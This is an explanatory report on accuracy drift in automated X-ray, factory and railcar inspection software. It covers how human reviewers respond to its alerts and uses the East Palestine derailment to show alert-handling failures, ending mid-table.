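Gaus and colleagues describe the transfer between their two scanners as remarkably good, and for Faster R-CNN it was. That program detected practically all the weapons on the scanner it was trained for. On a third maker's scanner, it detected 81% after training on the Smiths images and 64% after training on the Nuctech images. The third set of bags may have been harder, so the new scanner may not account for the whole drop. Even so, a carrier whose software stays accurate after one change of scanner can't assume it will stay accurate after the next.

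Software that recognises batteries by their density and effective atomic number depends on exact measurements, so it may be more sensitive to differences between machines than software that detects guns and knives, which have distinctive metal shapes.

People may not be able to see these differences. *Exploring Endogenous Shift for Cross-Domain Detection* (2022) introduced a set of baggage images from three scanners to study the usually inconspicuous changes that come from the hardware. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) used these images to test ten programs, training them on one scanner and testing them on another. When trained on the second scanner, YOLOv8, a widely used program, scored 45 on the first and 62 on the third. The best program, Co-DETR, scored 57 and 70 on the same tests. The results depended heavily on both the program and the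 new scanner. The study has no scores for programs on the scanner they were trained on, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they lost on a new one.

Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered without labelling images from the new scanner. In *ALDI-ray*, Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025) adapted a program using unlabelled images from it, which raised the program's average score on the same three scanners from 40 to 56. Their results by object type instead average about 50 before and 62 after, so the exact gain is uncertain. For power banks, the category closest to undeclared batteries, the score rose from 66 to 73.

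### Altered lighting and viewpoint

Research on factory inspection offers the best evidence of how changes in the photographs affect accuracy. Many factory inspection programs learn what defect-free products look like and flag anything unusual. Researchers score them by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC above.

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, took a standard set of product photographs and randomly darkened some, zoomed out on others and left the rest alone. The scores of two of the strongest programs fell, one from 97.7% to 68.1% and the other from 96.4% to 62.3%. The score of a program they trained partly on artificial defects fell only from 94.9% to 94.1%.

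*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) found much smaller losses with real changes of lighting. Two versions of a program lost 5.1 and 1.7 percentage points under one condition, and both lost less than 0.3 under another. These figures are rough because they come from a single training run with only 4 to 12 defect-free images of each product in each condition.

The size of the changes and the method of scoring may each explain part of this difference. Efe and Temizel put altered and unaltered images into one test, so a darkened photograph of a defect-free product could outscore an unaltered photograph of a defective one. *Reproducing INP-Former* scored each lighting condition separately.

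Calculating the AUROC separately for each condition can hide a serious problem. Suppose dim light raises every item's score by the same amount. Within the dim images, defective items still score higher than sound ones, so the AUROC stays the same. But many sound items now exceed the old threshold, and reviewers get many more false alarms. If dim light instead lowers every score, the software misses defects that fall below the threshold, again with no change in the AUROC. An operator therefore needs to know the detection and false-alarm rates at the threshold it uses. *NFAD* (2026) describes the false-alarm problem, the more noticeable of the two, in which a change of lighting, background or camera makes sound items look abnormal.

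A loss of accuracy can also have a cause other than drift. PatchCore, a well-known inspection program, scores 99.1% on one popular set of images and 71.0% on another that includes changes of lighting, background and viewpoint. *SPARC* (2026) attributes such gaps partly to different products and harder defects. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) tested PatchCore on the second set with and without the changes, and it scored 70.3% with them and 71.9% without. Nearly all of the 28-point gap therefore probably comes from the harder task. The other five programs in that test lost between 3.0 and 11.5 points when the changes were included.

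Artificial changes such as noise and blur lowered scores far more in the same study. PatchCore's score fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and another program's fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing. A laboratory test with edited images could therefore exaggerate the effect of ordinary weather, or understate it if the edits are milder than a real snowstorm.

Changes in lighting remain an open problem. *SuperAD* (2025) cites a program whose score for locating defects fell by 51.1% when the lighting varied, and *SuperADD* (2026) describes a 2026 competition designed around such changes.

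The older railcar trials are weaker evidence for the size of the loss. KLD's software did worse with broken springs on the CSX line than on the test track, but the CSX line had only two known broken springs, too few to show how much harder the new site made detection. A better test would send the same known defects past a portal in summer and winter, by day and by night, and with clean and dirty lenses.

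### Why the alert count hides a loss

Operators already count alerts, so they can look for drift by plotting the count on a *control chart*. The chart shows the usual average, with limits three standard deviations above and below it. If nothing has changed, a count should very rarely fall outside the limits.

Suppose the detection rate in the earlier example of 100,000 items falls from 95% to 70%, while the number of false alarms stays at 1,998:

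alerts before = 95 + 1,998 = 2,093

alerts after = 70 + 1,998 = 2,068

The software misses 30 defects instead of 5, but the alert count falls by only 25, or about 1.2%. Chance alone makes the count vary from one batch to the next, with a standard deviation of

√(100,000 × 0.02093 × 0.97907) ≈ 45

The chart's limits are therefore about 1,957 and 2,229. After the loss, only about one batch in 150 would fall below the lower limit. Even if the software stopped detecting defects altogether, the average count would be 1,998, which is still inside the limits.

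Averaging many batches reduces the effect of chance, but the operator would need about 30 batches, or three million items, to notice a fall of 25 alerts per batch. By then something else would probably have changed. For example, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.025% would add 25 alerts per batch and cancel the fall.

The same chart clearly shows an increase in false alarms. If the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 3%, the count rises to about 3,092. Staff will notice the extra work even without a chart and may raise the threshold in response, which causes more missed defects. Without other monitors, an operator is therefore likely to overlook drift that lets defects through while correcting drift that adds false alarms.

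Counting only confirmed defects works better. That count falls from 95 to 70, while it varies by about 10 by chance, so a few batches would be enough to raise suspicion. But the count would also fall to 70 if the software still detected 95% of defects and the traffic contained only 74, which might happen when a railway has just repaired many of its cars.

Comparing portals can help tell these explanations apart. If the same cars pass two portals and one finds far fewer missing bolts, the fault is probably in that portal's cameras or lights. The comparison won't reveal a bad software update that reached every portal on the same day.

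For the most dangerous defects, even confirmed monthly counts are too small to reliably reveal a drop in accuracy. Norfolk Southern's 85 top-tier defects in 2024 average about seven a month. If the detection rate fell from 95% to 70%, that average would drop to about five, but chance alone moves the monthly count by two or three.

### Other monitors

An operator can combine several monitors that detect different problems:

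| Monitor | Best at detecting | Likely to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Image-quality checks | Dirt, dim lamps, ageing detectors | New items and new rules |
| Comparison with training images | New car types, packaging or scanners | New rules and very small defects |
| Confidence scores | Items the software finds hard to classify | Confident mistakes |
| Scheduled seeded tests | Lower detection of the test defects | Defects unlike those in the test |
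| Repair-shop findings | Misses in real traffic | Recent changes |

The simplest image-quality check uses a fixed target. A rail portal can photograph a marked board before each train and measure the image's brightness and sharpness, and a parcel carrier can scan a standard test object every morning. Measuring the images is better than glancing at them, because people may not notice differences between scanners that affect the software.

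*AdverX-Ray* (2025) describes a more elaborate check for medical X-ray machines. Software learns the fine detail of normal images and checks new images for differences. Its developers had no images from faulty machines, so they X-rayed a clock at different doses instead. They expect software that detects these changes to detect real faults too, but they have yet to confirm this.

An image check is more useful if the operator knows how image quality affects detection. Kompanets and colleagues fitted a curve relating detection to image resolution. With a similar curve, a railway could set a minimum image quality based on how many defects it is willing to miss.

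Comparing recent images with the training images can reveal changes in content as well as quality. Software turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its main features, and the monitor measures how far the numbers for recent images are from those for the training images. This would probably have detected the holiday bags in EASA's trial. It might also trigger a warning about fresh paint or light snow that doesn't affect accuracy, so a warning is a reason to test whether accuracy has fallen.

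A monitor can also track the software's scores. If more items than usual score close to the threshold, the software may be less able to separate sound items from defective ones. But this check can miss errors that receive extreme scores. If a new step on some cars covers the place where a bolt should be, the software might give all those cars very low defect scores, and the average score would look better than before.

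Seeded tests measure detection directly by putting known defects through the system. Suppose staff test 20 different defects each month and investigate if the software misses four or more. Software with a 95% detection rate would miss that many in about one test in 60. If the rate fell to 70%, it would do so in about nine tests out of ten. Twenty defects are therefore enough to notice a large fall in detection, but establishing that the miss rate is low takes more.

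Reusing the same defects helps reveal drift, although it weakens estimates of the miss rate. If the system found a particular missing bolt every month for a year and now fails to, something in the system has probably changed. The operator should still add new defects as the traffic changes, and should include some physical test objects because tests on stored images can't reveal a dirty lens.

Repair shop findings help show how well the portal detects real defects, rather than planted ones. If mechanics find 50 defects a month during scheduled work and the portal's detection rate falls from 95% to 70%, the number it had already flagged drops from about 47 to 35. But if cars reach the shop three months after passing the portal, a decline that begins in January won't show until April. Parcel carriers have even less evidence of this kind, since they rarely open a parcel unless it has raised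 suspicion.

### Retraining and updates

Retraining on recent images can correct drift, and reviewed alerts are the easiest source of examples because staff have already judged them. But they don't include any defects that the software missed. In the example, after the detection rate fell to 70%, the reviewed alerts would include 70 real defects and 1,998 false alarms, but none of the 30 missed defects.

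Suppose all 30 missed defects are on a new type of car. Retraining on the alerts would give the software more examples of defects it already detects and teach it to avoid false alarms, but it wouldn't teach it to detect defects on the new cars. If the developers also used cleared items as examples of sound ones, the result could be worse, because the 30 defects would be labelled as sound and the software might learn to clear them more confidently.

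A test that uses only old alerts has the same bias. The old version flagged all 70 of those defects, so it automatically scores 100%. A new version that found 65 of the 70 and all 30 of the others would score 93% and appear worse, although it would have raised the real detection rate from 70% to 95%.

Developers therefore need examples from outside the alerts, such as a random sample of cleared items that staff have inspected, defects found by repair shops, and defects planted on purpose. They should keep some of these examples back for testing.

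Adaptation with unlabelled images also needs care. In the method Heidari and colleagues used, one copy of the program makes predictions about images from the new scanner and another copy learns to match them. This saves a lot of labelling, but the second copy can learn the first one's mistakes. The average score rose, but the score for umbrellas fell from 85 to 77. An update to a railway's inspection program could likewise improve the average but get worse at finding cracked wheels, so the railway should compare versions separately for each critical defect.

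The safest way to introduce a new version is to run it beside the old one for a while. Both receive the same images, but only the old version's results determine what happens to a car or parcel. Staff then check the items for which the two versions' results differ.

For example, suppose that out of 100 defects, both versions find 92, only the old one finds 3, only the new one finds 4, and both miss 1. The new version finds 96 instead of 95, which is too small a difference to show that it is better. But staff can look at the three defects that only the old version finds. If those are all cracked wheels and the four that only the new version finds are bent handholds, the railway should not install the new version yet.

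Checking the cases where the two versions disagree can't reveal a defect that both missed. Agreement between programs is also weak evidence of accuracy, since Cohen and colleagues found some programs that agreed with each other but performed poorly. The operator needs random checks and seeded tests for the new version as well.

A side-by-side trial in summer also shows little about how well the new version works in snow. Testing it on stored winter images can partly make up for this, and stored images of critical defects let the operator test it without waiting years for enough new ones. Before the new version replaces the old one, the developers have to set its threshold again, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in both.

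A railway can then switch over one portal at a time and keep the old version ready in case the new one does badly. The software should stay frozen between updates, as ENIQ recommends for blind trials. It also helps to store the version number with every result, so that when a repair shop reports a missed defect months later, staff can find out which version missed it.

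## How well do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Reviewers who see only a machine's alerts can dismiss its false alarms, but they can't find the defects it missed. In experiments, professional airport screeners also ignored many correct alarms and missed most of the explosives that their software had not marked. This is partly because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Adding known test targets to reviewers' work helps them find similar targets, and sending serious alarms straight to a physical check prevents reviewers from wrongly dismissing them.

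### What a reviewer can recover

In the earlier example, the software finds 95 of 100 defects. If reviewers see only the alerts and confirm 90% of the real ones, they act on 85.5 defects on average (95 × 0.90). The software misses 5 defects and the reviewers dismiss another 9.5, so 14.5 get through, nearly three times as many as without the review. The review may still be worth having because it removes most of the 1,998 false alarms.

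For any combination of software and people,

overall detection rate = d × c + (1 − d) × u

where d is the software's detection rate, c is the share of its real alerts that lead to action, and u is the share of its misses that people find. If people see only the alerts, u is zero and the overall rate can't exceed d.

A separate human inspection of every item can catch some of the defects the software misses. If the inspector finds 80% of defects and makes errors independently of the software, and the operator acts on anything either one flags, the overall detection rate is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 99%. The table is also based on the assumptions that reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms and that the separate inspector flags 1% of sound items.

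| Arrangement | Defects found, of 100 | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 95 | 1,998 |
| Reviewer checks the alerts | 85.5 | about 100 |
| Separate inspection, action if either finds a fault | 99 | about 2,980 |
| Separate inspection, action only if both do | 76 | about 20 |

Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but means more defects are missed. If two reviewers in turn must confirm each alert, as in EASA's airport trial, and each confirms 90% of the correct alerts, the overall detection rate falls to about 77%.

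The 99% figure is usually too optimistic, because the same dirt or ladder can hide a defect from both the camera and the inspector. The inspector may also look less carefully when they know the software raised no alert. If they find only one of the five defects the software missed, rather than four, the number that get through rises from one to four. Their average wouldn't show this, since finding 79 of the other 95 defects would still give them an overall detection rate of 80%.

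### Rare defects

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked untrained volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a follow-up with X-ray images of bags, the miss rate rose from 20% when half of the images contained a target to 46% when only 2% did.

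Professionals show the effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested new security officers in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers searched five sets of X-ray images for guns, knives and bombs, which were rare in every set except the fourth. The officers did better on that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

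Detection also depends on how rare each type of target is. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found that it fell steeply for the rarest types. Their data came from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

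Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People could still tell targets from other objects about as well as before, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. The Federal Railroad Administration's track study found a similar bias towards reporting no defect. The usual measure of this bias is

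c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z is the same conversion as in the formula for d′, and a higher c means that the person needs more evidence. (This c is unrelated to the one in the overall detection rate.) Someone who finds 87.5% of targets with a false-alarm rate of 12.5% has a c of 0 and a d′ of 2.3. If c rises to 0.6 and d′ stays the same, the miss rate goes from 12.5% to 29% and the false-alarm rate falls to 4%.

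Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in the size of the shift. The average may be too high, because the smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Even so, the shift was large and appeared across many kinds of search.

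Most of the experiments had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, close to that of the alert queue in the earlier example, where about 1 in 22 alerts is real. Reviewers of such a queue should therefore expect to dismiss some real defects, especially types that rarely appear. Checking cleared items is much harder, because only about 1 in 19,600 has a defect. Few experiments have tested people at such a low prevalence, but the results from the game suggest that an operator should measure how well its checkers perform before relying on them.

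A searcher can miss a target by not looking at it, or by looking at it and deciding that it's harmless. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking research, explains that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. An alert that marks the suspicious part should help the reviewer look at it, but the reviewer still has to decide whether it's defective.

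That decision may be enough to bring the low-prevalence effect back. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe earlier experiments in which people picked the object that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was present. The effect disappeared, and people often picked the real target. But the effect returned when other researchers added a second step, in which people said whether the chosen object really was a target. Reviewing alerts resembles this second step, except that software makes the first choice.

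### Ignored alarms and trusted silence

Reviewers can trust an automated aid too little or too much. After many false alarms, they may start to ignore real ones, which is called the *cry-wolf effect*. They may also assume that an image without an alarm is safe and stop searching it properly, which is a form of automation bias.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, found both mistakes among professional airport screeners. They tested 100 screeners but later excluded two because of a data mix-up. Each screener examined 384 X-ray images, 16 of which contained a simulated explosive. One group had no software. A second had software that marked possible explosives, and saw electronic devices by themselves in trays. A third had the same software but saw the devices inside packed bags.

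The software marked 75% of the explosives and raised false alarms on 9% of the other images. It helped screeners find explosives in trays. With packed bags, screeners ignored many of its alarms and missed many explosives. They also missed most of the explosives that the software had not marked, which Huegli and colleagues attribute to over-reliance.

A likely explanation is that screeners can check the software's judgement on an easy image but not on a cluttered one. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) had earlier found, in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, that professional screeners followed alarms less often when the target was difficult to recognise. Reviewers may therefore be least able to correct the software on the images where it most needs correcting.

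The 2020 study recommends giving operators clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of the alarms are real. In a summary of that work, Huegli (2021) says that people's willingness to act on alarms depends on the share that are real. In the 2022 experiment, about 27% of alarms were real. In EASA's trial, screeners suspected a prohibited battery in only about one in 15 of the bags flagged for batteries, so the cry-wolf effect could be stronger there. EASA concluded that screeners adapted well but asked for a fuller study of human factors before wider use.

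When defects are rare, the share of alerts that are real will nearly always fall below the 50% mark. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a detection rate of 95%, the software would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.095% of sound items for half of its alerts to be real. The software in the earlier example wrongly flags about 20 times as many. Operators therefore need to tell reviewers what to do with an alert that is probably false but might be serious.

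The simplest instruction is to send every alarm for a physical check. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler et al., 2018) compared this with letting screeners dismiss alarms on screen. Sending every alarm for a check gave better detection, with slightly more false alarms.

The formula at the start of this section shows why. Suppose the software marks 75% of targets, and screeners confirm 80% of those and find 20% of the rest (the last two figures are invented). The overall detection rate is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 65%, which is lower than the software's rate alone. With automatic referral of everything the software marks, the rate is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 80%. Huegli and colleagues recommend automatic referral after their 2022 experiment.

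### An alarm in the wrong place

A false alarm can also mark a harmless part of an image that contains a real target elsewhere. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had up to 15 seconds for each of 534 images, 128 of which contained a simulated explosive, gun or knife. The software searched only for explosives. In every group, it correctly marked 48 of the 64 explosives and raised 32 false alarms, but the placement of the false alarms differed. They were all on harmless bags in one group, all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image in another, and split evenly between the two in a third.

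Screeners missed more knives when the software marked the wrong part of the bag. The software wasn't designed to find knives, but its mark apparently drew their attention away from the rest of the image. Huegli and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which misplaced marks caused students to miss most of the targets.

A railway reviewer checking an alert about a bent handhold may overlook a cracked wheel in the same photograph. If the reviewer's screen shows only a close-up of the marked part, other defects may not appear.

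All these airport experiments were simulations, and threats are much rarer in real work. In the 2025 experiment, 24% of the images contained a prohibited item. Screeners could therefore miss more targets in real work, although they may also take more care when lives depend on it. The experiments did not cover railcars or lithium batteries, so their detection rates don't apply to either. The closest research to parcel inspection is probably on cargo screening. Sterchi (2017), in *How useful are assisted target recognition algorithms and training*, cites one study that found such software helped there.

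### Inserted test targets

Many airports add fictitious threats to the images their screeners see. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. A screener who reports a fictitious threat learns immediately that it was a test. A railway could similarly add photographs with known defects to its reviewers' queue.

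Becker and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether such additions help people find the real targets. In the first three, students looked for letters among similar letters, a much simpler task than inspecting a railcar. In the first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays, of which 10% contained a target. They found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 test displays with feedback. Scattering the tests through the session worked about as well as putting them in a single block.

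The third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students, who were looking for two different letters. The last row follows from the other two:

| Result when a target was present | Without added tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| Found it | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Never looked at it | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Looked at it but missed it | about 14% | about 12% |

When the tests were present, students looked first at objects that resembled the more common test target, but they didn't look at more objects. This would explain the main result of the second experiment, which had 160 students. When all the tests used one of the two letters, students found more of that letter but no more of the other. Even when only 20% of the tests used a letter, students got a little better at finding it.

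A railway that tests its reviewers only on missing bolts should therefore not expect them to get better at finding cracked wheels. The tests should cover every type of critical defect, including those the software rarely flags. The most dangerous types could appear more often in the tests than in traffic.

The evidence on side effects is mixed. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but the rates were only around 1%, so a small change would be hard to see. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of several remedies in an earlier study by Wolfe's group, only bursts of common targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

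Feedback can help or hurt detection. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned the right answer after every image. Because targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that people were right to report nothing, which may teach them to expect nothing. In the fourth experiment by Becker and colleagues, the benefit of added tests seemed to come from making targets appear more common rather than from feedback alone. An operator would probably do best to give immediate feedback on the inserted defects without confirming each correct dismissal of an ordinary alert.

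Inserted images also have to look real. According to a brief from the research centre CREST, it may not yet be possible to make projected threats realistic enough to change screeners' sense of how common targets are. Reviewers who learn to recognise edited photographs could score well on the tests and still miss real defects. Railways have an advantage because they can reuse genuine photographs of confirmed defects, as long as reviewers don't remember them.

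Inserting known cases doesn't always work better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen the same images.

### A human judgement before the machine's

Another possible remedy is to ask reviewers for their own opinion before they see the software's. That way, they can't take the lack of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong, and a misplaced mark can't distract them. This should make their errors more independent of the software's.

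The screener experiments don't test this order, because the screeners searched images that showed the software's marks. The remedy is also slow. At 23 seconds each, looking at all 100,000 items in the earlier example would take about 640 hours, compared with about 13 hours for the alerts alone. An operator could limit the remedy to a sample of items or to the most critical parts of a railcar.

A version that takes less work applies only to images already in the review queue. The reviewer first sees the whole image without a mark and records any defect, then sees what the software flagged. This might help reviewers find defects that the software missed in those images, but it can't recover defects in images that never reach the queue. The first judgement should be able to add a concern but not cancel an alert. Otherwise, the arrangement would become the one in the table that requires agreement,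 and it would lose defects that the software had found.

A second person can check the images instead of the same person looking twice. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence for this as inconclusive, because one study found that having two people search the same images reduced the low-prevalence effect and another found that it did not. The result probably depends partly on whether the two work separately, since someone who knows that a colleague has already cleared an image could become as complacent as someone who trusts the software.

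### Time limits and the review queue

European rules require airport screeners to take a break of at least 10 minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) point out in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* that this limit has no clear empirical basis. Breaks are still a sensible precaution, but a railway or parcel carrier has little reason to assume that reviewers become unreliable at exactly 20 minutes.

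Making people take longer over each image doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to Becker and colleagues, the low-prevalence effect persisted when researchers delayed people's responses, and also when an eye tracker showed people which parts of an image they had missed. Caruso and colleagues found no significant link between time limits and the size of the shift, though they note that experiments with short limits often used simpler images. Reviewers need enough time to look at an image, but requiring them to spend 30 seconds on each one won't make them expect a defect.

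Reducing false alarms is more promising, since the share of alerts that are real affects whether reviewers act on them. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more defects, so it's better to fix specific causes. For example, the software can put bolts hidden by a ladder on a separate list for someone to check at the train.

The operator can also add random cleared items to the review queue. This helps the operator count misses and gives reviewers a reason to search images that the software has cleared, but it makes real defects rarer in the queue. In the example, 95 of the 2,093 alerts (4.5%) are real. Adding 1,000 random cleared items lowers the share to about 3.1%, and also adding 60 known defects raises it to about 4.9%.

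For this to work, reviewers shouldn't be able to tell which images had an alert. Hiding the software's marks would ensure that, but it also removes a useful guide on the real alerts. As a compromise, reviewers could work with the marks for most of each shift and spend one short block on unmarked images that mix alerts, cleared items and known defects. The first experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that a single block can work as well as scattered tests, but nobody seems to have tried this exact mixture on inspectors.

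### Authority to stop a train or hold a parcel

A reviewer who recognises a possible defect still has to decide whether to act. If a wrong stop costs A and a missed defect costs B, acting is worthwhile on average when the chance of a defect is greater than

A/(A + B)

Suppose missing a defect is 1,000 times as bad as making an unnecessary check. The operator should then check any item with more than about a 0.1% chance of being defective. An average alert in the earlier example has a 4.5% chance, so every alert should go to a physical check, without reviewers dismissing any on screen. If missing a defect is only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9%, and it makes sense for reviewers to sort the alerts first. A railway could reasonably send all cracked-wheel alerts to a physical check and have reviewers sort the alerts for bent handholds.

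However, reviewers may not face the same consequences as the operator. Everyone notices when a train stops for no reason, but a crack that a reviewer dismissed may never be found. A reviewer who has to persuade a manager before stopping a train faces much the same pressure as the track inspectors whose employers penalise false alarms.

The screener experiments did not compare different levels of authority, but a simple calculation supports making alerts easy to act on and hard to dismiss. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly dismiss 10% of real alerts, and their errors are independent. If both must agree before a train is stopped, 19% of real alerts get no action. If either can stop the train alone, only 1% get no action. The second rule causes more unnecessary stops, so it suits the few alerts that could mean a derailment or a fire. Holding a parcel usually costs less than stopping a train,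 so parcel carriers can afford to apply the rule more widely.

### Loss of skill

Inspectors who spend years reviewing alerts may lose the ability to search a whole railcar or parcel without help, and new staff may never develop it. The airport experiments can't show whether this happens, because a 90-minute session, like that in the 2025 study, shows how people respond to software that day, not how their skills change over several years.

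Hättenschwiler and colleagues found that screeners with less than a year's experience gained substantially from the software. That is a good reason to give it to beginners, but it is also indirect evidence that beginners may have the most trouble when it fails. A railway that trains people only on the portal's alerts could end up with staff who have never had to find a defect on their own.

However, reviewing alerts may have advantages over searching thousands of sound items, which is tedious and which people do badly. In the example, a reviewer who looks at all 2,093 alerts sees 95 real defects, while an inspector who looks at 2,093 random items sees about two, so the reviewer gets about 45 times as much practice at recognising them. Seeing defects more often should also make the reviewer more willing to report them, and the 2013 study of new airport screeners suggests that this willingness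 can last for a while after targets become rare again.

But the extra practice covers only the defects the software finds. In the letter experiments, seeing one target more often didn't help students find the other. Reviewers might become very good at recognising missing bolts while losing the habit of looking for damage that no program covers, such as the shattered wheel rim that people spotted in images from the test track near Pueblo.

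Rotating staff between the review desk and ordinary inspections should help preserve their ability to find defects that the software hasn't marked. An operator can also measure this ability by testing the same people once or twice a year on unmarked images or railcars with known defects. If their results hold steady on marked images but get worse on this test, they are losing the skill the operator will depend on when the software is unavailable.

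## What should happen after an alert, a breakdown or an unreadable scan?

An alert prevents an accident only if somebody acts on it in time. In 2023, a trackside detector flagged a failing wheel bearing about 40 minutes before a train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, but the railway's rules didn't require anyone to stop the train. Operators need to decide in advance who must act on each alert and how quickly, and what to do when there is no usable scan. They also need enough staff to carry out those plans, which is harder to ensure once software has replaced much of the labour.

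### The East Palestine derailment

On the evening of 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a 149-car Norfolk Southern train derailed. Three tank cars of hazardous liquids broke open, a fire started, and about 2,100 residents had to leave their homes for five days. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ 2023 1813* (2024), the train derailed because a wheel bearing on the 23rd car overheated until it failed.

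Railways look for such bearings with *hot bearing detectors*, infrared sensors beside the track that measure how much hotter each bearing is than the air. A sound bearing usually runs 20 to 25°F above air temperature. Norfolk Southern's system compared the readings with fixed limits and simple rules, and used no machine learning. The case is still relevant to camera portals and X-ray software because the main failure came after the measurement, and alerts from those systems also depend on response rules and busy staff.

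A bearing more than 200°F above air temperature triggered an absolute alert, which went by radio to the crew and electronically to a remote desk. Lesser signs triggered a non-critical alert. These included a reading above 170°F, a bearing 115°F hotter than the one at the other end of its axle, and a sharp rise between detectors. The train passed 11 detectors in its last 120 miles or so:

| Detector | Time | Bearing above air temperature | Alert |
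|---|---|---|---|
| First eight | 2:45 to 7:13 pm | 21 to 44°F | None |
| Sebring | Before 8 pm | 38°F | None |
| Salem | 8:13 pm | 103°F | Non-critical: temperature spike |
| East Palestine | 8:52 pm | 253°F | Absolute |

A security camera on a nearby building filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing as it passed the Salem detector. The detector measured only 103°F because it reads the bearing's surface, which presumably heats up later than the inside. Investigators later tested the detectors and found that they worked as intended. The railway didn't own the camera and had no access to its footage.

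The alert from Salem had the code 953, for a single spike. Under the procedure, the desk analyst had to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the network operations centre. The procedure set no deadline, didn't require an inspection, and didn't specify what the operations centre should do with the email or who should take over if the analyst failed to respond. Code 853, for a bearing that ran hot over several detectors, did require an inspection.

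One analyst, working from home on a 12-hour shift, was watching the alerts for the whole network. He was handling absolute alerts on three other trains and didn't notice the one from Salem. Nineteen miles later, the bearing passed the East Palestine detector, and the radio alarm reached the crew 34 seconds later. The engineer was already braking for a red signal, and the train derailed about a minute later.

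Progressive Railroading reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, also blamed the overheated bearing. The two agencies seem to differ on how much staffing mattered. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that the desk's procedures and its single analyst may both have contributed. But *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (Los Angeles Times, 2024), an account of the NTSB's findings, reports that the missed alert would not have led to action anyway, because there was only one elevated reading.

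The rule was probably the bigger problem. An alert stops a train only if somebody notices it and then stops the train. If noticing an alert almost never leads to a stop, hiring more analysts makes little difference. At Salem there may have been a small chance of a stop, since the analyst was supposed to talk to the crew, who might have decided to stop and look. The analyst thought more workers would help catch such alerts, according to WFMJ's *Norfolk Southern worker says he was simultaneously managing other trains*.

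### Alert rules that leave time to act

Lowering the absolute limit from 200°F to 170°F wouldn't have changed anything at Salem, where the reading was 103°F. If the bearing kept heating at a steady rate, it passed 170°F about 9 miles later and 200°F about 12 miles later, and there was no detector at either point. A limit of 100°F would have caught it, but might also have stopped many trains with sound bearings. A rule based on the temperature rise between detectors would probably cause fewer unnecessary stops. The bearing had warmed by 65°F in the 11 miles since Sebring, and the system had already classified this as a spike. The Federal Railroad Administration thought the crew might have found the bearing if that alert had required them to stop and inspect the train.

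Detectors spaced closer together would also have helped. On the same assumption of steady heating, a detector 15 miles past Salem would have read about 220°F and sounded the absolute alarm 4 miles earlier. The train averaged about 30 miles an hour on this stretch, so the crew would have gained roughly eight minutes. But if most of the heating happened in the last few miles, that detector might have read less than 200°F.

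Every alert needs a deadline because the train keeps moving while an analyst reviews it. At 44 miles an hour, the train's speed at the last detector, a five-minute delay lets it travel nearly 4 miles. The rule should also cover what happens if nobody responds. For a spike like the one at Salem, the system could wait two minutes for the analyst and then radio the crew to stop and inspect the bearing. The crew would then get the alert even if the analyst was busy.

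Email is a poor way to send an urgent warning. WYSU's *Norfolk Southern deploys high-speed inspection portal near East Palestine* reports that a federal review of Norfolk Southern's safety culture criticised the railway for emailing detector findings instead of using a faster, more direct method. As a result, some data never reached the people responsible for fixing the problem.

A simple model shows how much a second or third analyst can help. Suppose three alerts arrive per hour at random times and each takes ten minutes on average. (Both figures are invented.) The standard queueing formula for call centres gives the chance that a new alert finds every analyst busy:

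| Analysts on duty | Chance that a new alert has to wait |
|---|---|
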